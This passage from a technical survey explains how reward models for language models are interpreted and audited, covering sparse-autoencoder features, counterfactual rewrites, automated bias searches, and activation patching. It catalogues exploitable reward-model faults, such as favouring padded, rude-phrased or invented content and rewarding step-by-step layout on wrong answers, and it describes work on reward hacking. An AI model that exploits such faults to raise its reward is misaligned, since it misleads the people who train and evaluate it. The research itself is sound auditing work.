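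Zhang and colleagues tested the feature most closely associated with safe answers by multiplying its weight by a constant. On a different benchmark, this raised the scores of the preferred answers to safety questions and hardly changed the scores of the other answers. This is better evidence than the feature's name, since it shows where the feature is active in new data. However, they tested only one feature, which they chose because it seemed likely to work.

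The 4.3-billion-parameter version of SARM scored 73.6 on RewardBench 2. Skywork-Llama-8B, an opaque reward model with 7.5 billion parameters, scored 71.8, and ArmoRM scored 66.5. SARM's score dropped to 68.4 when an untrained layer of the same size replaced the autoencoder's encoder, so the learned features help. But Zhang and colleagues don't report a result for an ordinary reward model that ends at the same middle layer, which would be the natural comparison.

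### Selecting features by counting

*SparseRM* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) also uses a sparse autoencoder, but leaves the language model unchanged. It counts how often each feature is active in preferred and in rejected answers. For example, a feature that is active in 40% of the preferred answers and 10% of the rejected ones has a difference of 30 percentage points. SparseRM keeps the 128 features with the largest difference in favour of preferred answers and the 128 with the largest difference in favour of rejected ones.

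Each of these features corresponds to a direction in the space of activations. The reward model calculates how far the answer's activations point in each direction, rather than using the features' strengths directly. A small neural network then turns the resulting 256 numbers into a score. Its hidden layer can combine the numbers in complicated ways, so the score, unlike SARM's, isn't a sum of readable terms. A reader can still see which directions the network uses and how they relate to the preferences.

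Liu and colleagues compared SparseRM with a version that received all the activations of the same layer. The accuracies were nearly identical:

| Input to the small network | SafeRLHF | Red-Teaming | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| All activations | 94.7% | 90.3% | 93.6% |
| Selected features (SparseRM) | 94.4% | 90.2% | 93.6% |
| Random directions | 93.0% | 88.0% | 90.7% |

In the last row, directions chosen at random lost only about one to three percentage points of accuracy, so most of the accuracy on these datasets doesn't depend on having meaningful features. High accuracy is therefore weak evidence that the selected features are the right explanation of the preferences.

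### Reasons before the score

A generative reward model avoids the problem of naming, because it writes its explanation in ordinary language. *EnGRICH* (2026), for example, writes a critique of two answers and then chooses A or B. *Reward Auditor* (2025) describes one way to turn such a choice into a number:

score for A = log P("A" | prompt, both answers, explanation)

If the model gives "A" a probability of 0.9 after writing its explanation, the score is −0.11, compared with −0.51 for a probability of 0.6.

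For the boiling-water question, the model might explain that A gives the correct temperature while B adds irrelevant remarks, then give the verdict "A" and a score of −0.11. This is much easier to read than 192 weighted features. But the formula contains the two answers as well as the explanation, so the model can base its verdict directly on the answers, for instance on their length, and the explanation may have little influence on it. Nothing in the design forces the score to follow from the reasons, whereas in a tree the path to the leaf determines the reward.

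Some designs separate the text from the score even further. In *Learning Latent Reasoning Traces for Scalar Reward Models End-to-End* (2026), a language model writes its own criteria, assesses each answer against them, and gives it a mark from 0.0 to 10.0. A scalar reward model then reads this text and computes each answer's reward from its own activations at the position just before that answer's mark, so the mark a reader sees is not the reward. In a model that reads from left to right, the mark can't influence the reward for that answer either, because it comes after that position.

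Written criteria would make a score more readable if each criterion had its own points and a simple formula added them up. A reader could then redo the sum and see which criterion decided the result. This system's instructions, however, require only one overall mark per answer. Even with separate points, a judgement such as "3 out of 5 for tone" would still come from an opaque network, much like ArmoRM's ratings.

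### Does the reason decide the verdict?

Most of the evidence concerns whether a model's reasons match people's. Wang and colleagues at Alibaba, who trained a reward model on the HelpSteer3 comments, also tested 19 leading language models as judges. Each model listed five reasons before its verdict, and another model counted how many of the human expert's points those reasons covered. Even the best models covered only about 40% of the points. OpenAI's o3 and o3-mini chose the right answer about equally often, but o3-mini covered almost 50% fewer of the expert's points. In the example with the advertisements, o3 found three of the four points that o3-mini had missed.

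*EnGRICH* uses a similar comparison but also takes into account how many claims the critique makes:

F1 = 2M / (a + h)

M is the amount of agreement, a is the number of claims in the critique, and h is the number of points on the human list. A critique with five claims that matches two of four human points gets 4/9, or 0.44. One with twelve claims that matches the same two points gets 0.25. A model therefore can't improve its result by listing everything that might be wrong.

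A high score on either measure shows that the critique is plausible, but not that it is faithful. A model could list all the points a human expert would make and still choose an answer because it is longer. A low score is just as ambiguous, since a critique that mentions emoji would be faithful if the model does judge by them.

Wang and colleagues provide more direct evidence. Their failed attempt to train on reasons alone showed that a model can write good reasons and then choose against them. This form of training was unusual, so the result doesn't show how often other generative reward models do the same.

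Sun and colleagues made controlled changes to 2,000 written judgements. Some changes kept the judgement valid, such as adding a true but minor advantage of the losing answer, while others introduced a flaw. They checked whether their scores for the quality of the reasons fell only after the second kind of change. This tests the tool that grades the reasons, but not whether the verdict would have changed if the reasons had.

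To test that, one would keep the two answers, replace the critique with one that argues for the other side, and recalculate the probability of the verdict. A drop in the probability of "A" from 0.9 to 0.2 would mean the verdict depends heavily on the critique, whereas a drop to only 0.88 would mean the critique has little effect. One would also have to test the model with no critique. If it still gives "A" a probability of 0.9, it may have written the critique to fit a verdict it would have reached anyway.

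### Does readability cost accuracy?

The four designs cover the six kinds of reward model in the table. Their results differ, partly because some designs make more of the calculation readable than others.

| Reward model | Compared with | Result | What stays opaque |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward tree | Neural network on the same tasks | Median regret of 0.04 to 0.12, compared with about 0 | Nothing after the measurements |
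| Differentiable tree, single leaf | Neural network on the same data | Better on CartPole, 4 to 5 points lower on digits, much lower on Atari | What a check responds to in a complex picture |
| ArmoRM | The reward model it was built on | 89.0 and 83.6 on RewardBench | How the network arrives at each rating and weight |
| SARM | Skywork-Llama-8B | 73.6 and 71.8 on RewardBench 2 | How the earlier layers produce the features |
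| SparseRM | The same activations without selection | 0 to 0.3 points lower | The language model and the small network's combinations |
| Written reasons | Scalar model trained on the same data | Mixed | Whether the verdict follows from the reasons |

The last row refers to policies that Liu and colleagues trained using different reward models, including two generative ones, JudgeLM and GRAM. With a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model, safety on SafeRLHF was 78.8% for JudgeLM, 79.3% for GRAM and 78.7% for a standard scalar model. With 2 billion parameters, the figures were 75.0%, 79.0% and 77.9%. Here, too, any loss in performance seems to depend more on the particular reward model than on whether it generates text.

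The trees come closest to making the whole reward readable, but they also show the clearest loss in performance. ArmoRM and SARM did as well as opaque models or better, but only their final sum can be inspected, because billions of parameters produce the ratings or features that go into it. Their results show that the last step can be made readable without hurting performance, but can't show that a fully readable reward model for language would do as well.

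Kalra and Brown's two ways of scoring give the cleanest measure of how readability affects performance, because both use the same tree and differ only in readability. Using a single leaf did not reduce performance on CartPole, but reduced it by 2.8 percentage points on four digits and 4.4 points on ten. In Breakout, the single leaf did slightly better in one training variant (16.6 compared with 12.8) and much worse in the other (15.0 compared with 29.3). Kalra and Brown suspect that single-leaf rewards may be too sparse to guide an agent through a complex game.

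A reward model that predicts preference labels more accurately can still train a worse policy. The aircraft trees predicted the labels better than neural networks on two tasks but trained worse agents. In the SparseRM experiments, the version with all the activations was slightly more accurate, but the policies trained with the more readable SparseRM did better on all three datasets, for example by 79.9% to 78.7% on SafeRLHF. Liu and colleagues attribute this to the policy's own answers, which differ from the training data. The features SparseRM selected changed less between the two than the full activations did, so SparseRM may have lost some accuracy on familiar answers and gained some on new ones.

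## What can be learned by testing a language reward model from outside?

ArmoRM and SARM make only the last step of the calculation readable, and most reward models don't make even that step readable. Anyone who can run a reward model can still score as many answers as they like, so they can change an answer and see how its score changes, as the auditor did with the padded answer about boiling water. These tests don't require access to the model's weights, but it is hard to change a text in only one respect.

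### Which changes flip a preference?

Jiang, Bewley and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Language Reward Models via Contrastive Explanations*, explain why a reward model scores one answer above another. They use 15 attributes, including helpfulness, harmlessness, clarity, correctness and verbosity. For each attribute, GPT-4o picks out the relevant words in each answer. It then rewrites each answer with a focus on those words, making the higher-scoring answer worse in that respect and the lower-scoring one better. This produces 30 rewrites for each pair.

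The reward model scores each rewrite, and the program compares that score with the other original answer's score. If the order has reversed, the rewrite is a counterfactual, which suggests that the changed attribute matters to the preference. If the order is the same, the rewrite is a semifactual. Suppose the padded answer about boiling water scores 2.0 and the short one scores 1.0. A much terser version of the padded answer that scores 0.8 is a counterfactual, because it now ranks below the short answer. A version that gives the wrong temperature but still scores 2.0 is a semifactual.

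An attribute's preference flip rate is the share of pairs in which rewriting an answer to change that attribute flips the reward model's preference. The rate also depends on how far apart the original scores were, since a drop of 0.5 in the preferred answer's score flips the preference when the gap was 0.2 but not when it was 2.0. On one dataset, the largest of three reward models flipped much more often than the others when GPT-4o improved the lower-scoring answer, whatever the attribute. That model may react more strongly to every change, or it may score the original answers closer together.

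These three were small open models with 0.4 to 1.4 billion parameters. Jiang and colleagues found at least one flip for both answers in 69% and 80% of the pairs, respectively, from two branches of HH-RLHF, a public preference collection, where the answers are short. In HelpSteer2, where the answers are much longer, they found this in only 33% of pairs. When GPT-4o made random changes instead, the rates were 22%, 21% and 4%.

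One result suggests that the flip rates reflect real differences between the models. Only one of the three was trained on the harmlessness branch of HH-RLHF. When GPT-4o worsened the preferred answers in that branch, this model's ranking of the attributes correlated only weakly with the rankings of the other two (0.16 and 0.10, compared with 0.68 between those two). Harmlessness was among the attributes it was most sensitive to.

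Two reward models can also make the same choice for different reasons. In one example, both models scored an answer that withheld information about the owner of a phone number higher than one that tried to find it. For the model without harmlessness training, five rewrites flipped the preference, including one that made the answer less polite and one that made it less assertive. For the other model, only the rewrites for sensitivity (how the answer handles private information) and informativeness did. Jiang and colleagues conclude that the other model's preference has a more trustworthy basis, but this is a single example that they selected because it fitted the general pattern.

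The rewrites also revealed an unexpected fault. To make an answer less appropriate, GPT-4o often inserted "the hell" into a question such as "What do you mean?", and the score sometimes went up. Jiang and colleagues collected 110 pairs of answers with and without the phrase and tested five reward models on them. The three small models scored the rude version higher in 75%, 51% and 56% of the pairs, and two models with 8 billion parameters did so in 30% and 15%. The model with 15% was at the time the best on RewardBench among those with fewer than 10 billion parameters. This evidence is convincing because the change is tiny and easy to see.

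### Why a rewrite changes more than intended

Most rewrites don't isolate a single attribute so cleanly. In their prompt, Jiang and colleagues name one attribute but also ask GPT-4o to make the answer better or worse overall than the competing answer, so an answer rewritten for clarity may also gain a useful fact.

One test removed the instruction to centre the changes on the words picked out beforehand. On the helpfulness branch, the share of pairs in which both answers had at least one rewrite that didn't flip the preference then fell from 74% to 13%. In the other 87%, all 15 rewrites of at least one answer flipped the preference, whatever the attribute. If the rewrites for every attribute flip the preference, a flip from the "clarity" rewrite is little evidence of how clarity affects it.

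A language model told to change only one thing in a text may change other things too. *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) reports that GPT-4o nearly always corrects typos while changing something else. If a reward model gives lower scores to text with typos, comparing the scores of an original and its rewrite measures the effect of the corrections as well as the intended change.

Comparing unedited answers that have an attribute with those that lack it doesn't solve the problem. Long answers may also be more careful or better formatted than short ones, so the measured effect of length would include the effects of care and formatting.

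### Rewriting twice

What Reber and colleagues want to know is the average treatment effect, a term that also appears in medical trials:

effect = average of [R(answer with the attribute) − R(same answer without it)]

Only one of the two versions exists, so a language model has to write the other. In RATE, it rewrites the answer to reverse the attribute and then rewrites the result to reverse it back. The calculation ignores the original's score and compares the two rewrites:

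- If the original had the attribute, the effect is R(second rewrite) − R(first rewrite).
- If the original lacked it, the effect is R(first rewrite) − R(second rewrite).

Both versions have now been through the rewriter, so neither has typos.

Reber and colleagues tested this on film reviews. The property they chose, whether a review starts with a vowel, shouldn't matter. They added typos only to the reviews that started with a vowel. The table uses their scores for two reviews, the first with typos in 30% of its words.

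| Original review | Original | First rewrite | Second rewrite | Effect from one rewrite | Effect from two |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starts with a vowel, has typos | −7.6 | −5.6 | −5.6 | −7.6 − (−5.6) = −2.0 | −5.6 − (−5.6) = 0.0 |
| Starts with a consonant, no added typos | −5.2 | −5.2 | −5.1 | −5.2 − (−5.2) = 0.0 | −5.2 − (−5.1) = −0.1 |
| Average | | | | −1.0 | −0.05 |

With a single rewrite, starting with a vowel seems to lower a review's score by 1.0 points. This apparent effect comes entirely from the typos in the first review, and the second rewrite removes nearly all of it. In the full experiment, the single-rewrite estimate moved further below zero as the share of words with typos increased, while the double-rewrite estimate stayed close to zero.

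Let a be what the attribute adds to the score, s what the original's style adds, and c what the rewriter's style adds. Leaving out whatever never changes, an original with the attribute scores a + s, the first rewrite scores c, and the second scores a + c. Subtracting the first rewrite's score from the original's gives (a + s) − c, which mixes the attribute with the change of style. Subtracting it from the second rewrite's score gives (a + c) − c = a.

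Reber and colleagues prove that the estimate is correct on average if the rewriter's side effects are the same on average in both directions and add to the score without interacting with the attribute. They don't claim that real rewrites always meet these conditions.

One of the published RATE samples shows how the first assumption can fail. To make a positive answer negative, GPT-4o changed a list of what a criminal justice degree is "able to" do into a list of what it is "unable to" do. ArmoRM's score fell from 0.107 to 0.039, then rose to 0.109 when GPT-4o made the answer positive again. RATE attributes the 0.070 difference between the two rewrites to tone, but the negative version also makes different claims about the degree. Rewriting twice can't cancel this side effect because it appears in only one direction.

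### How strong is the preference for length?

The correction can greatly change the estimated effect of an answer's length on its score, and a preference for long answers is one of the best-known faults of reward models. Reber and colleagues print eight randomly chosen answers from ELI5, a collection of explanations for lay people, with their ArmoRM scores. One is a carelessly typed answer about the history of shooter games. Its score rose from 0.117 to 0.155 when GPT-4o lengthened it, but fell only to 0.147 when GPT-4o shortened it again. Most of the rise therefore came from the rewriting itself rather than the added length. Across the eight answers, the average estimated effect of length is 0.019 with one rewrite and 0.002 with two. Eight answers are too few to measure ArmoRM's preference for length.

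For several leading reward models, RATE gave much smaller estimates of the effects of length, complexity and helpfulness than a simple comparison of answers with and without each attribute, but larger estimates for sentiment. Reber and colleagues suggest that the reported length bias may be mainly an artefact of the simple comparison. They also looked at an NCSOFT reward model meant to correct several biases in an earlier model, FsfairX. Its improvement on length was smaller than it first appeared, and it may now penalise complex answers.

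In *One Bias After Another*, however, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) measured five high-quality reward models and still found problems with length, sycophancy and overconfidence. They also found that scores depended on the order of the answers and favoured the styles of particular language models. These findings are compatible with RATE's, since a smaller length effect isn't zero and the two groups tested different models. An average can also hide a bias. If a reward model overrates long answers to simple questions and underrates long answers to difficult ones, its average length effect could be near zero, yet it could still teach a policy to pad its answers to simple questions.

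Rewriting twice is cheap enough for routine use, at about $60 for 25,000 film reviews. But the method measures only the reward model, and Reber and colleagues point out that it's unclear how an effect on the model's score influences the behaviour of a policy trained on that score.

### Training a model to write the explanations

Jiang and colleagues and Reber and colleagues could test only attributes that they had thought of in advance. He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *RewardExplainer*, instead train a language model to propose the reasons itself. This explainer reads two answers to the same prompt, knows which one scored higher, and lists "mechanisms", short descriptions of behaviour that may have earned the higher score. Its training has six steps:

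1. GPT-4o writes mechanisms for 4,825 pairs, and a smaller Qwen or Gemma model learns to imitate them. At this stage they are only plausible guesses.
2. The smaller model makes four attempts at each of 4,000 pairs, and a program removes duplicates.
3. Another language model checks that each mechanism is clearly present in the higher-scoring answer and absent or much weaker in the other. It also marks the phrases that show this.
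4. The same model adds the mechanism to the lower-scoring answer and removes it from the higher-scoring one, starting from the marked phrases and changing as little else as possible.
5. The reward model scores both edited answers. A mechanism passes if adding it raises the score and removing it lowers the score.
6. The explainer trains with DPO, with the mechanisms that passed as the preferred option and an equal number of others as the rejected one.

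After training, the explainer needs only to read a new pair, without any rewriting.

In one published example, the prompt asks why cattle can fly, and the mechanism being tested is that the answer responds directly before giving background. When the editing model added "No—cattle cannot fly" to the start of the lower-scoring answer, the score rose from 0.297 to 3.031. When it moved the direct response in the other answer to the end, the score fell from 7.062 to 5.750, so the mechanism passed both tests. But the lower-scoring answer had been muddled and referred to cattle's "wings or the ability to fly", so the new sentence also made it more accurate, which may account for part of the 2.7-point rise.

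Another example would worry an auditor more, because a reward model called RM-Mistral gave points for the layout of a wrong answer. The prompt was to solve 2v − 24 + 26 = 0, whose solution is −1. The model gave 4.8 points to an answer that worked through the steps and arrived at 24, and 2.4 points to a bare answer of 4. The explainer identified the step-by-step layout as a mechanism. Adding such steps raised the score by 1.3 points, and removing them lowered it by 3.6.

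Testing in both directions gives some of the protection of a double rewrite. Suppose the editing model also polishes every text it edits, which raises each score by 0.5. Adding a useless mechanism then raises the score, as the first test requires, but removing it raises the score too, so it fails the second test. A real mechanism passes both only if it raises the score by more than 0.5 on its own. Testing in both directions doesn't help when a side effect always accompanies the mechanism, such as a correct fact that the editing model adds and removes along with it.

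### How good are the explanations?

He and colleagues graded three mechanisms for each of 300 new pairs. The table shows how many passed both tests, for three reward models.

| Source of the mechanisms | FsfairX | Skywork-V2 (1.7B) | RM-Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attributes from Jiang and colleagues' list | 21.1% | 23.1% | 19.2% |
| GPT-4o | 35.6% | 35.0% | 38.1% |
| Qwen3-4B explainer, imitation only | 32.3% | 27.1% | 38.0% |
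| Qwen3-4B explainer, after DPO | 48.4% | 41.4% | 42.9% |

The explainer trained only to imitate GPT-4o never outperformed it, so the improvement comes from the reward model's feedback. Results were also stable across three separate training runs on RM-Mistral, at 42.9%, 44.5% and 44.1%.

Still, more than half the mechanisms fail in every case, and the tests aren't strict. Only the direction of the change counts, so a rise of 0.01 is as good as a rise of 3. If edits moved the scores up or down at random, a quarter of all mechanisms would pass both tests. (This is only a rough floor, since the figures may also count mechanisms that the editing model couldn't test as failures.)

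The explainer in the bottom row also has an advantage, because it was trained on the same kind of test used to grade it. The pairs were new and a different model edited the text (GPT-5.4-mini in training, GPT-5-mini in grading), so the explainer hadn't just memorised the answers. But it may have learned to name behaviour that is easy to add or remove in a sentence, such as restating the question, and to avoid naming behaviour that is hard to edit, such as careful reasoning.

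He and colleagues include one test that wasn't used to select the training data. A judge model sees a single mechanism and the two answers in random order, and uses only that mechanism to decide which answer should score higher. On FsfairX, it picked the answer with the higher reward 91.6% of the time after DPO, compared with 73.6% before. This shows that the mechanisms fit the higher-scoring answers better, but not that they caused the scores. For example, the mechanism "uses bullet points" identifies the higher-scoring answer whenever only that answer has bullet points, whether or not the reward model responds to them.

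The top row is unfair to the older method. GPT-4o read each pair and chose three attributes from the list of 15, whereas Jiang and colleagues rewrite the answers for all 15 and report which rewrites flip the preference. The 21.1% therefore measures how well GPT-4o guesses from a list of broad terms. Many of these terms also lack a direction. "Verbosity", for example, doesn't indicate whether the reward model favours more of it or less.

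### Can the explanations help to repair a reward model?

He and colleagues then used the explainer to look for faults. They took 50 pairs per reward model and kept a mechanism only if it passed both tests and the reward model disagreed with the human preference. GPT-5.5 combined the remaining mechanisms into a short list. For RM-Mistral, there were six:

- padding an answer with repetition
- formal or technical wording
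- repeating details from the prompt
- mentioning related topics nobody asked about
- more decisive wording
- precise statements of uncertainty, such as "80–90% confidence"

For the repair, GPT-4o inserted one of these faults into answers that people had rejected and left the preferred answers unchanged. A second call to GPT-4o checked that the fault appeared only in the rejected answer and that the preferred answer was still better. Training on these pairs teaches the reward model that the fault doesn't make a worse answer better. FsfairX was trained on 811 such pairs, mixed with the same number of ordinary ones.

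Extra training alone could have helped, so He and colleagues trained a second copy of each reward model on the same total number of ordinary pairs. RewardHackBench and JudgeBiasBench test whether superficial features mislead a reward model, while JudgeBench tests its general ability.

| Reward model | Test | Original | Ordinary pairs only | With repair pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FsfairX | RewardHackBench | 70.2 | 74.8 | 77.8 |
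| | JudgeBiasBench | 62.6 | 65.1 | 70.4 |
| | JudgeBench | 58.6 | 59.4 | 60.3 |
| RM-Mistral | RewardHackBench | 70.2 | 76.2 | 78.7 |
| | JudgeBiasBench | 69.0 | 70.1 | 74.5 |
| | JudgeBench | 63.5 | 61.6 | 62.2 |
| Skywork-V2 (1.7B) | RewardHackBench | 76.9 | 77.6 | 78.0 |
| | JudgeBiasBench | 75.8 | 76.4 | 76.6 |
| | JudgeBench | 70.7 | 71.5 | 70.3 |

Without the control, the repair would look much more effective than it was. FsfairX gained 7.6 points on RewardHackBench, but ordinary pairs alone account for 4.6 of them. The repair pairs added 3.1 points for FsfairX and 2.5 for RM-Mistral. For Skywork, the most recent of the three models, they added only 0.4 points, which could easily be chance, and it scored slightly lower on JudgeBench than it did with ordinary pairs. The gains on JudgeBiasBench are more convincing for FsfairX and RM-Mistral, at 5.3 and 4.4 points over the control.

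The results by category don't closely match the list of faults. Several of the six faults involve style, but in RewardHackBench's style category, FsfairX and RM-Mistral scored at most about a point higher on ordinary pairs than on repair pairs.

The experiment also can't show how much the explainer contributed. Length and overconfidence were already well-known faults, and about a fifth of the explainer's training pairs came from collections of known reward hacking. A useful further control would be to insert faults from an existing list and see whether the reward model improved just as much. New training data is one way to repair a reward model. *BiasReducer* (2026) instead changes only the weights that turn the model's last activations into a score.

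### Searching without a list

An explainer that learns from known faults may miss unfamiliar ones. Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026), in *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, have a language model propose biases in plain words and refine them over several rounds. Such a search can collect many independent guesses and keep the best. In an evolutionary search, the language model instead develops the promising guesses, for example by making "favours odd formatting" more specific.

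The evolutionary version did better in *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*. The search rediscovered known biases and found new ones in Skywork-V2-8B, a leading open reward model. The model often wrongly favoured answers with redundant spacing, an attribute that a person writing a list would be unlikely to think of. It also often favoured answers with invented content, which is more serious because a policy could learn to make things up.

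A search like this can find only what a language model proposes. Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, avoid this limit for one-token answers by testing all of them. They give the reward model a question, "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?", and have it score every token in its vocabulary as a complete answer. Sorting the scores gives the highest-scoring ("optimal") and lowest-scoring ("pessimal") tokens. This method doesn't use a rewriter, so it has no rewriting side effects to correct.

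Scoring every one-token answer is practical because a model's vocabulary is finite. Llama 3 models have roughly 128,000 tokens, and Gemma 2 models have roughly twice as many. Trying every two-token answer would require about 16 billion scores for Llama 3, so the method can't extend to whole sentences. Some tokens are only fragments of words, and others differ only by a leading space.

The researchers tested ten reward models and found that they ranked one-word answers to a philosophical question very differently, even when the models came from the same developer. Some of these models were close together on the RewardBench leaderboard. Two Skywork models based on Gemma 2, for instance, were third and fifth in January 2025. A reward model's benchmark results evidently leave out a lot about how it scores text. But one-word answers are unlike most of the text on which these models trained, and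 a strange score for a single token doesn't show how the model would score that word in a paragraph.

A follow-up, *Reward models inherit value biases from pretraining* (2026), uses word lists from psychology to make the differences easier to interpret. Ten leading open reward models differed along several dimensions of human values depending on the language model they were built on. Those based on Llama favoured words for agency, such as achievement and competence, while those based on Gemma favoured words for communion, such as warmth and connection. Preference labels alone wouldn't explain this influence, since it comes from a model that existed before the labels were collected. According to the paper's reproducibility statement, the code for the token search is public, so other people can run it on a new reward model.

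### Using the tests as training data

He and colleagues find faults in a finished reward model and then retrain it. Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, put similar rewrites into the training data from the start. Their method, Crome, begins with ordinary preference pairs and a rubric of qualities that should affect the score, such as accuracy, and then adds two kinds of pairs.

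The first kind of pair contains an answer and a version of it that is better or worse in one quality from the rubric, with the better version preferred. A reward model that had mostly learned to score answers by length would get many of these pairs wrong, because replacing a correct temperature with a wrong one, for example, does not change an answer's length.

The second kind of pair teaches the reward model what to ignore, because both answers are labeled equally good. One way to make such a pair is to put two answers under a question that neither addresses. For example, the short and padded answers about boiling water are equally useless under "Who wrote *Hamlet*?", where neither the correct temperature nor the remarks about kettles matter. If the reward model still scores the padded answer higher, it must be responding to something other than how well the answer fits the question.

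The usual loss can handle these ties by counting each option for half, as Christiano and colleagues did with clips that annotators called equal. If the padded answer scores 1.0 higher, the loss is the average of 0.31 and 1.31, or 0.81. If the scores are equal, the loss is 0.69, the lowest possible for a tie. Training therefore pushes the scores together without anyone having to identify length as the cause of the difference. That is an advantage over the repair pairs, which each target a fault that somebody has already identified.

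The first kind of pair still depends on the rubric. If the rubric leaves out a quality that people care about, such as a considerate tone in medical advice, no pair trains the reward model to favor it, and the ties may train it to ignore tone. Crome's neutral pairs reduce this risk when the question is irrelevant to both answers, but the reward model could still learn to ignore tone everywhere, rather than only when an answer misses the question. Rewriting real answers to relevant questions in a more and a less considerate tone, as in RATE, would show which it had learned.

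## What can be read from a reward model's internal activations?

Rewriting an answer can show that a step-by-step layout raises a reward model's score, but not where in the network the increase comes from. If the model is free to download, researchers can also record its activations at every layer, alter some of them, and see how the score changes. Researchers developed most of the tools for this on models that write text, and the tools need some changes to work on a reward model.

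### One row of weights instead of a vocabulary

A text-generating model ends in a table with one row of weights for each token in its vocabulary. The model multiplies its final activations by each row to score every token as the possible next one. The logit lens, a common tool for studying such models, applies the same table to the activations of an earlier layer. This shows which token would score highest if the model stopped at that layer.

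In a reward model, a single row of weights called the reward head replaces the table. It turns the final activations into one number:

r = w · h_final + b

Here h_final is the list of activations at the answer's last token (4,096 numbers in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model), w is the reward head's list of weights, and b is a constant. The dot means the model multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results. Mohammed Suhail Nadaf's software library *reward-lens*, released in April 2026, adapts the logit lens and several related tools by replacing their vocabulary table with w.

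### Splitting the score

Each layer of these networks has an attention part, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward part, which processes each token separately. Both add their output to a running total and leave the rest of it as it was. The final activations are therefore the sum of the starting values and everything the layers have added. Multiplying each item in this sum by w splits the score:

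r = w · h_start + Σ (w · attention output + w · feed-forward output) + b

The sum runs over all the layers. A model with 32 layers has 64 such components, so the score is the sum of 65 contributions and a constant. This split doesn't need a baseline, unlike Integrated Gradients or Shapley values.

This breakdown of the reward into contributions is not fully exact. Llama models rescale the running total before it reaches the reward head, and Nadaf treats this rescaling as part of w. But the size of the rescaling depends on the answer, so contributions to two different answers aren't on quite the same scale.

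The library's version of the logit lens multiplies the running total after each layer by w, for both the preferred and the rejected answer. Subtracting one result from the other gives the gap between the two answers after that layer.

### Where the preference forms

Nadaf tested this on two reward models, Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B and ArmoRM, using about 695 answer pairs from RewardBench for each. He counted a preference as formed at the first layer where the gap reached half its final value. The table gives the average position of that layer, from 0 at the start of the network to 1 at the end, with the standard deviation in brackets.

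| Pairs about | Skywork | ArmoRM |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 0.90 (0.13) | 0.73 (0.26) |
| Safety | 0.90 (0.11) | 0.78 (0.22) |
| Correctness | 0.91 (0.11) | 0.64 (0.34) |
| Verbosity | 0.93 (0.06) | 0.68 (0.24) |

In Skywork, the gap usually opens around layer 29 of 32. In both models, the last feed-forward layer was among the ten largest contributors in at least 192 of every 200 pairs on helpfulness, safety and correctness.

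An earlier layer of Skywork may already contain the information about which answer is better, but in a form that w doesn't pick up, and the last layers may only convert it into one that w does. For text-generating models, the tuned lens reduces this problem by training a separate conversion for each layer, but reward-lens uses the same w for every layer.

ArmoRM's results are harder to interpret because the model has 19 rows of weights, one for each rating, and combines them differently for each prompt, while the library uses their plain average. Nadaf sees the earlier and more variable positions as a sign of ArmoRM's design, but they may also come from measuring along this average, which the model itself never uses.

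### Swapping one component at a time

The split shows how much each component adds to the score, but not how the score would change without that component, because every later layer takes the running total as input. Activation patching tests this directly. The program runs the model on the rejected answer and saves the output of one component, such as the attention part of layer 9. Then it runs the model on the preferred answer, replacing that component's output with the saved one. The change in the score shows how much the preferred answer's score depended on the component. Swapping in the other direction tests whether one component is enough to raise the rejected answer's score.

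Splitting the score takes about ten seconds per pair, but patching all 64 components takes about 30 minutes. Patching all 695 pairs would take two weeks per model on one graphics processor. Nadaf patched only three pairs, the first each for helpfulness, correctness and safety. For each pair, he ranked the components by the size of their contribution and by the size of their patching effect, then calculated the correlation between the two rankings. A correlation of 1 would mean the same order, −1 the reverse order, and 0 no relationship.

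| Pair | Skywork | ArmoRM |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | −0.445 | −0.282 |
| Correctness | −0.255 | +0.125 |
| Safety | −0.067 | +0.075 |
| Mean | −0.256 | −0.027 |

A layer's contribution did not predict its causal effect in these pairs. On Skywork's helpfulness pair, the last feed-forward layer contributed most, at 5.60 points, but patching any of the late feed-forward layers had almost no effect. Patching the first feed-forward layer had the largest effect, 30.31 points, although that layer's contribution was unremarkable.

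### How a contribution can have no effect

A network with three components can show how this happens. Suppose its activations consist of only two numbers. The first records whether the answer gives the right boiling point, and the second is the only one the reward head reads, so w = (0, 1). The components work in this order:

1. The detector adds 1 to the first number if the temperature is right.
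2. The writer adds 1 to the second number if the first number is 1.
3. The backup adds 1 to the second number if the first number is 1 and the second is still 0.

For an answer with the right temperature, the activations go from (0, 0) to (1, 0) and then to (1, 1). The score is 1, all of it contributed by the writer, and the backup adds nothing.

If we remove the writer, the activations are at (1, 0) when they reach the backup, which adds the missing 1, so the score is still 1. If we remove the detector instead, neither the writer nor the backup does anything, and the score falls to 0.

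| Component | Contribution to the score | Drop in the score without it |
|---|---|---|
| Detector | 0 | 1 |
| Writer | 1 | 0 |
| Backup | 0 | 0 |

The rank correlation between the two columns is −0.5. If an auditor deleted the largest contributor to stop the model from rewarding correct temperatures, nothing would change. Testing components one at a time is also misleading here, because the writer and the backup each look useless when tested alone, but removing both brings the score to 0.

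*The Hydra Effect* (2023) reports backups in real networks. Removing one attention layer from a text-generating model caused another to compensate, even in models whose training never involved switching parts off at random. Detectors in early layers are also plausible in reward models. In *SteerRM*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026) used sparse autoencoders to look for features that respond to formatting in six Llama-based reward models, and found most of them in layers 1 to 3. Suppressing ten such features raised accuracy by an average of 7.3 percentage points on the hard part of RM-Bench, a test in which the worse answer often looks better. The autoencoders came from the original Llama model and reproduced the reward models' activations well only up to layer 9, so this search would have missed features that exist only in later layers.

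### What six correlations can establish

Nadaf attributes the low correlations to backups, meaning that later components compensate when an earlier one is changed. That can't be the explanation for the last feed-forward layer, because only the rescaling and the reward head come after it and nothing is left to compensate. The 5.60 points appear to be the difference between this layer's contributions to the two answers. If so, swapping its output at the last token should change the score by roughly that much.

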